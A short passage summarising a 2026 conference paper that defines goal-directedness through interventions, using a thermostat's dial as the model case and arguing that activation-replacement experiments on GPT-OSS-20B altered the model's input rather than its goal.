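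*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes making interventions central to the definition of goal-directedness. It aims to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". By this standard, a thermostat stores a goal in its dial setting, even though it doesn't search. A planner whose objective is spread throughout its code might be hard to test.

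For a neural network, the equivalent of turning the dial would be to find an internal state that, when changed, makes the network head for a new target from many starting points. The experiments on GPT-OSS-20B did not show this. They replaced every layer's activations where the model processes the grid, which is much like showing it a different grid and so changes its input rather than its goal.
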